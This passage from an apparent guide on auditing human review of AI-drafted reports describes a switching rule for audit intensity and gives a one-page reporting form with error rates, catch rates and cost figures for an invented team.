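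Factories that inspect samples of incoming goods often use a switching rule. Inspection becomes stricter when two of the last five batches fail, and returns to normal after five batches in a row pass. The hypothetical team could double its audits when two of the last five months exceed a preset limit, so that it doesn't have to argue each time about whether a bad month was bad luck.

The team could run the planted-error test once or twice a year, with new errors each time, and the survey once a year. It needs to repeat all the measurements when it changes its AI model, its instructions to the AI, the kind of report it writes or a large share of its staff. A new model may have a lower error rate but make mistakes that are harder to see, so the team can't combine the new *q* with the old catch rate.

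### A one-page reporting form

The form below is filled in for the invented team. Someone judging another organisation's figures could use the left column as a list of questions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period, unit and number of outputs | One month; whole reports; 2,000 |
| AI system and version | Exact name, and the date of the last change |
| What counts as an error | A factual error the client would send back |
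| What counts as a check | Opening the source file, or other evidence of comparing the report with its source |
| Error rate before checks (*q*) | 7.4% (5.5% to 10.5%) |
| Coverage | 56% to 81%; the log alone shows 52% |
| Automatic checks, by name | None |
| Catch rate for real errors (*k*) | 34% (24% to 46%) |
| Escaped errors | 98 reports (59 to 160), from 300 random audits |
| Correct drafts rejected | 22 of about 1,850 (1.2%) |
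| Planted errors caught | 27 of 60 (33% to 58%); staff knew about the test |
| Self-reported checking | 34 of 40 people; not used in the estimates |
| Share of errors the auditors find | Not measured; if 90%, about 109 errors escaped |
| Assumed costs, and who pays | 5 minutes to find an error and 10 to repair it, paid by the team; 600 for a missed error, paid mostly by clients |
| Break-even error rate | 0.85% |
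| Judgement | Too many errors escape if a missed one costs more than about three hours |
| Targets or bonuses tied to these figures | None |
| Who did the audit | Two people from another department, who didn't see the first reviewers' verdicts |
| Next measurement | Next month, or sooner if the AI changes |
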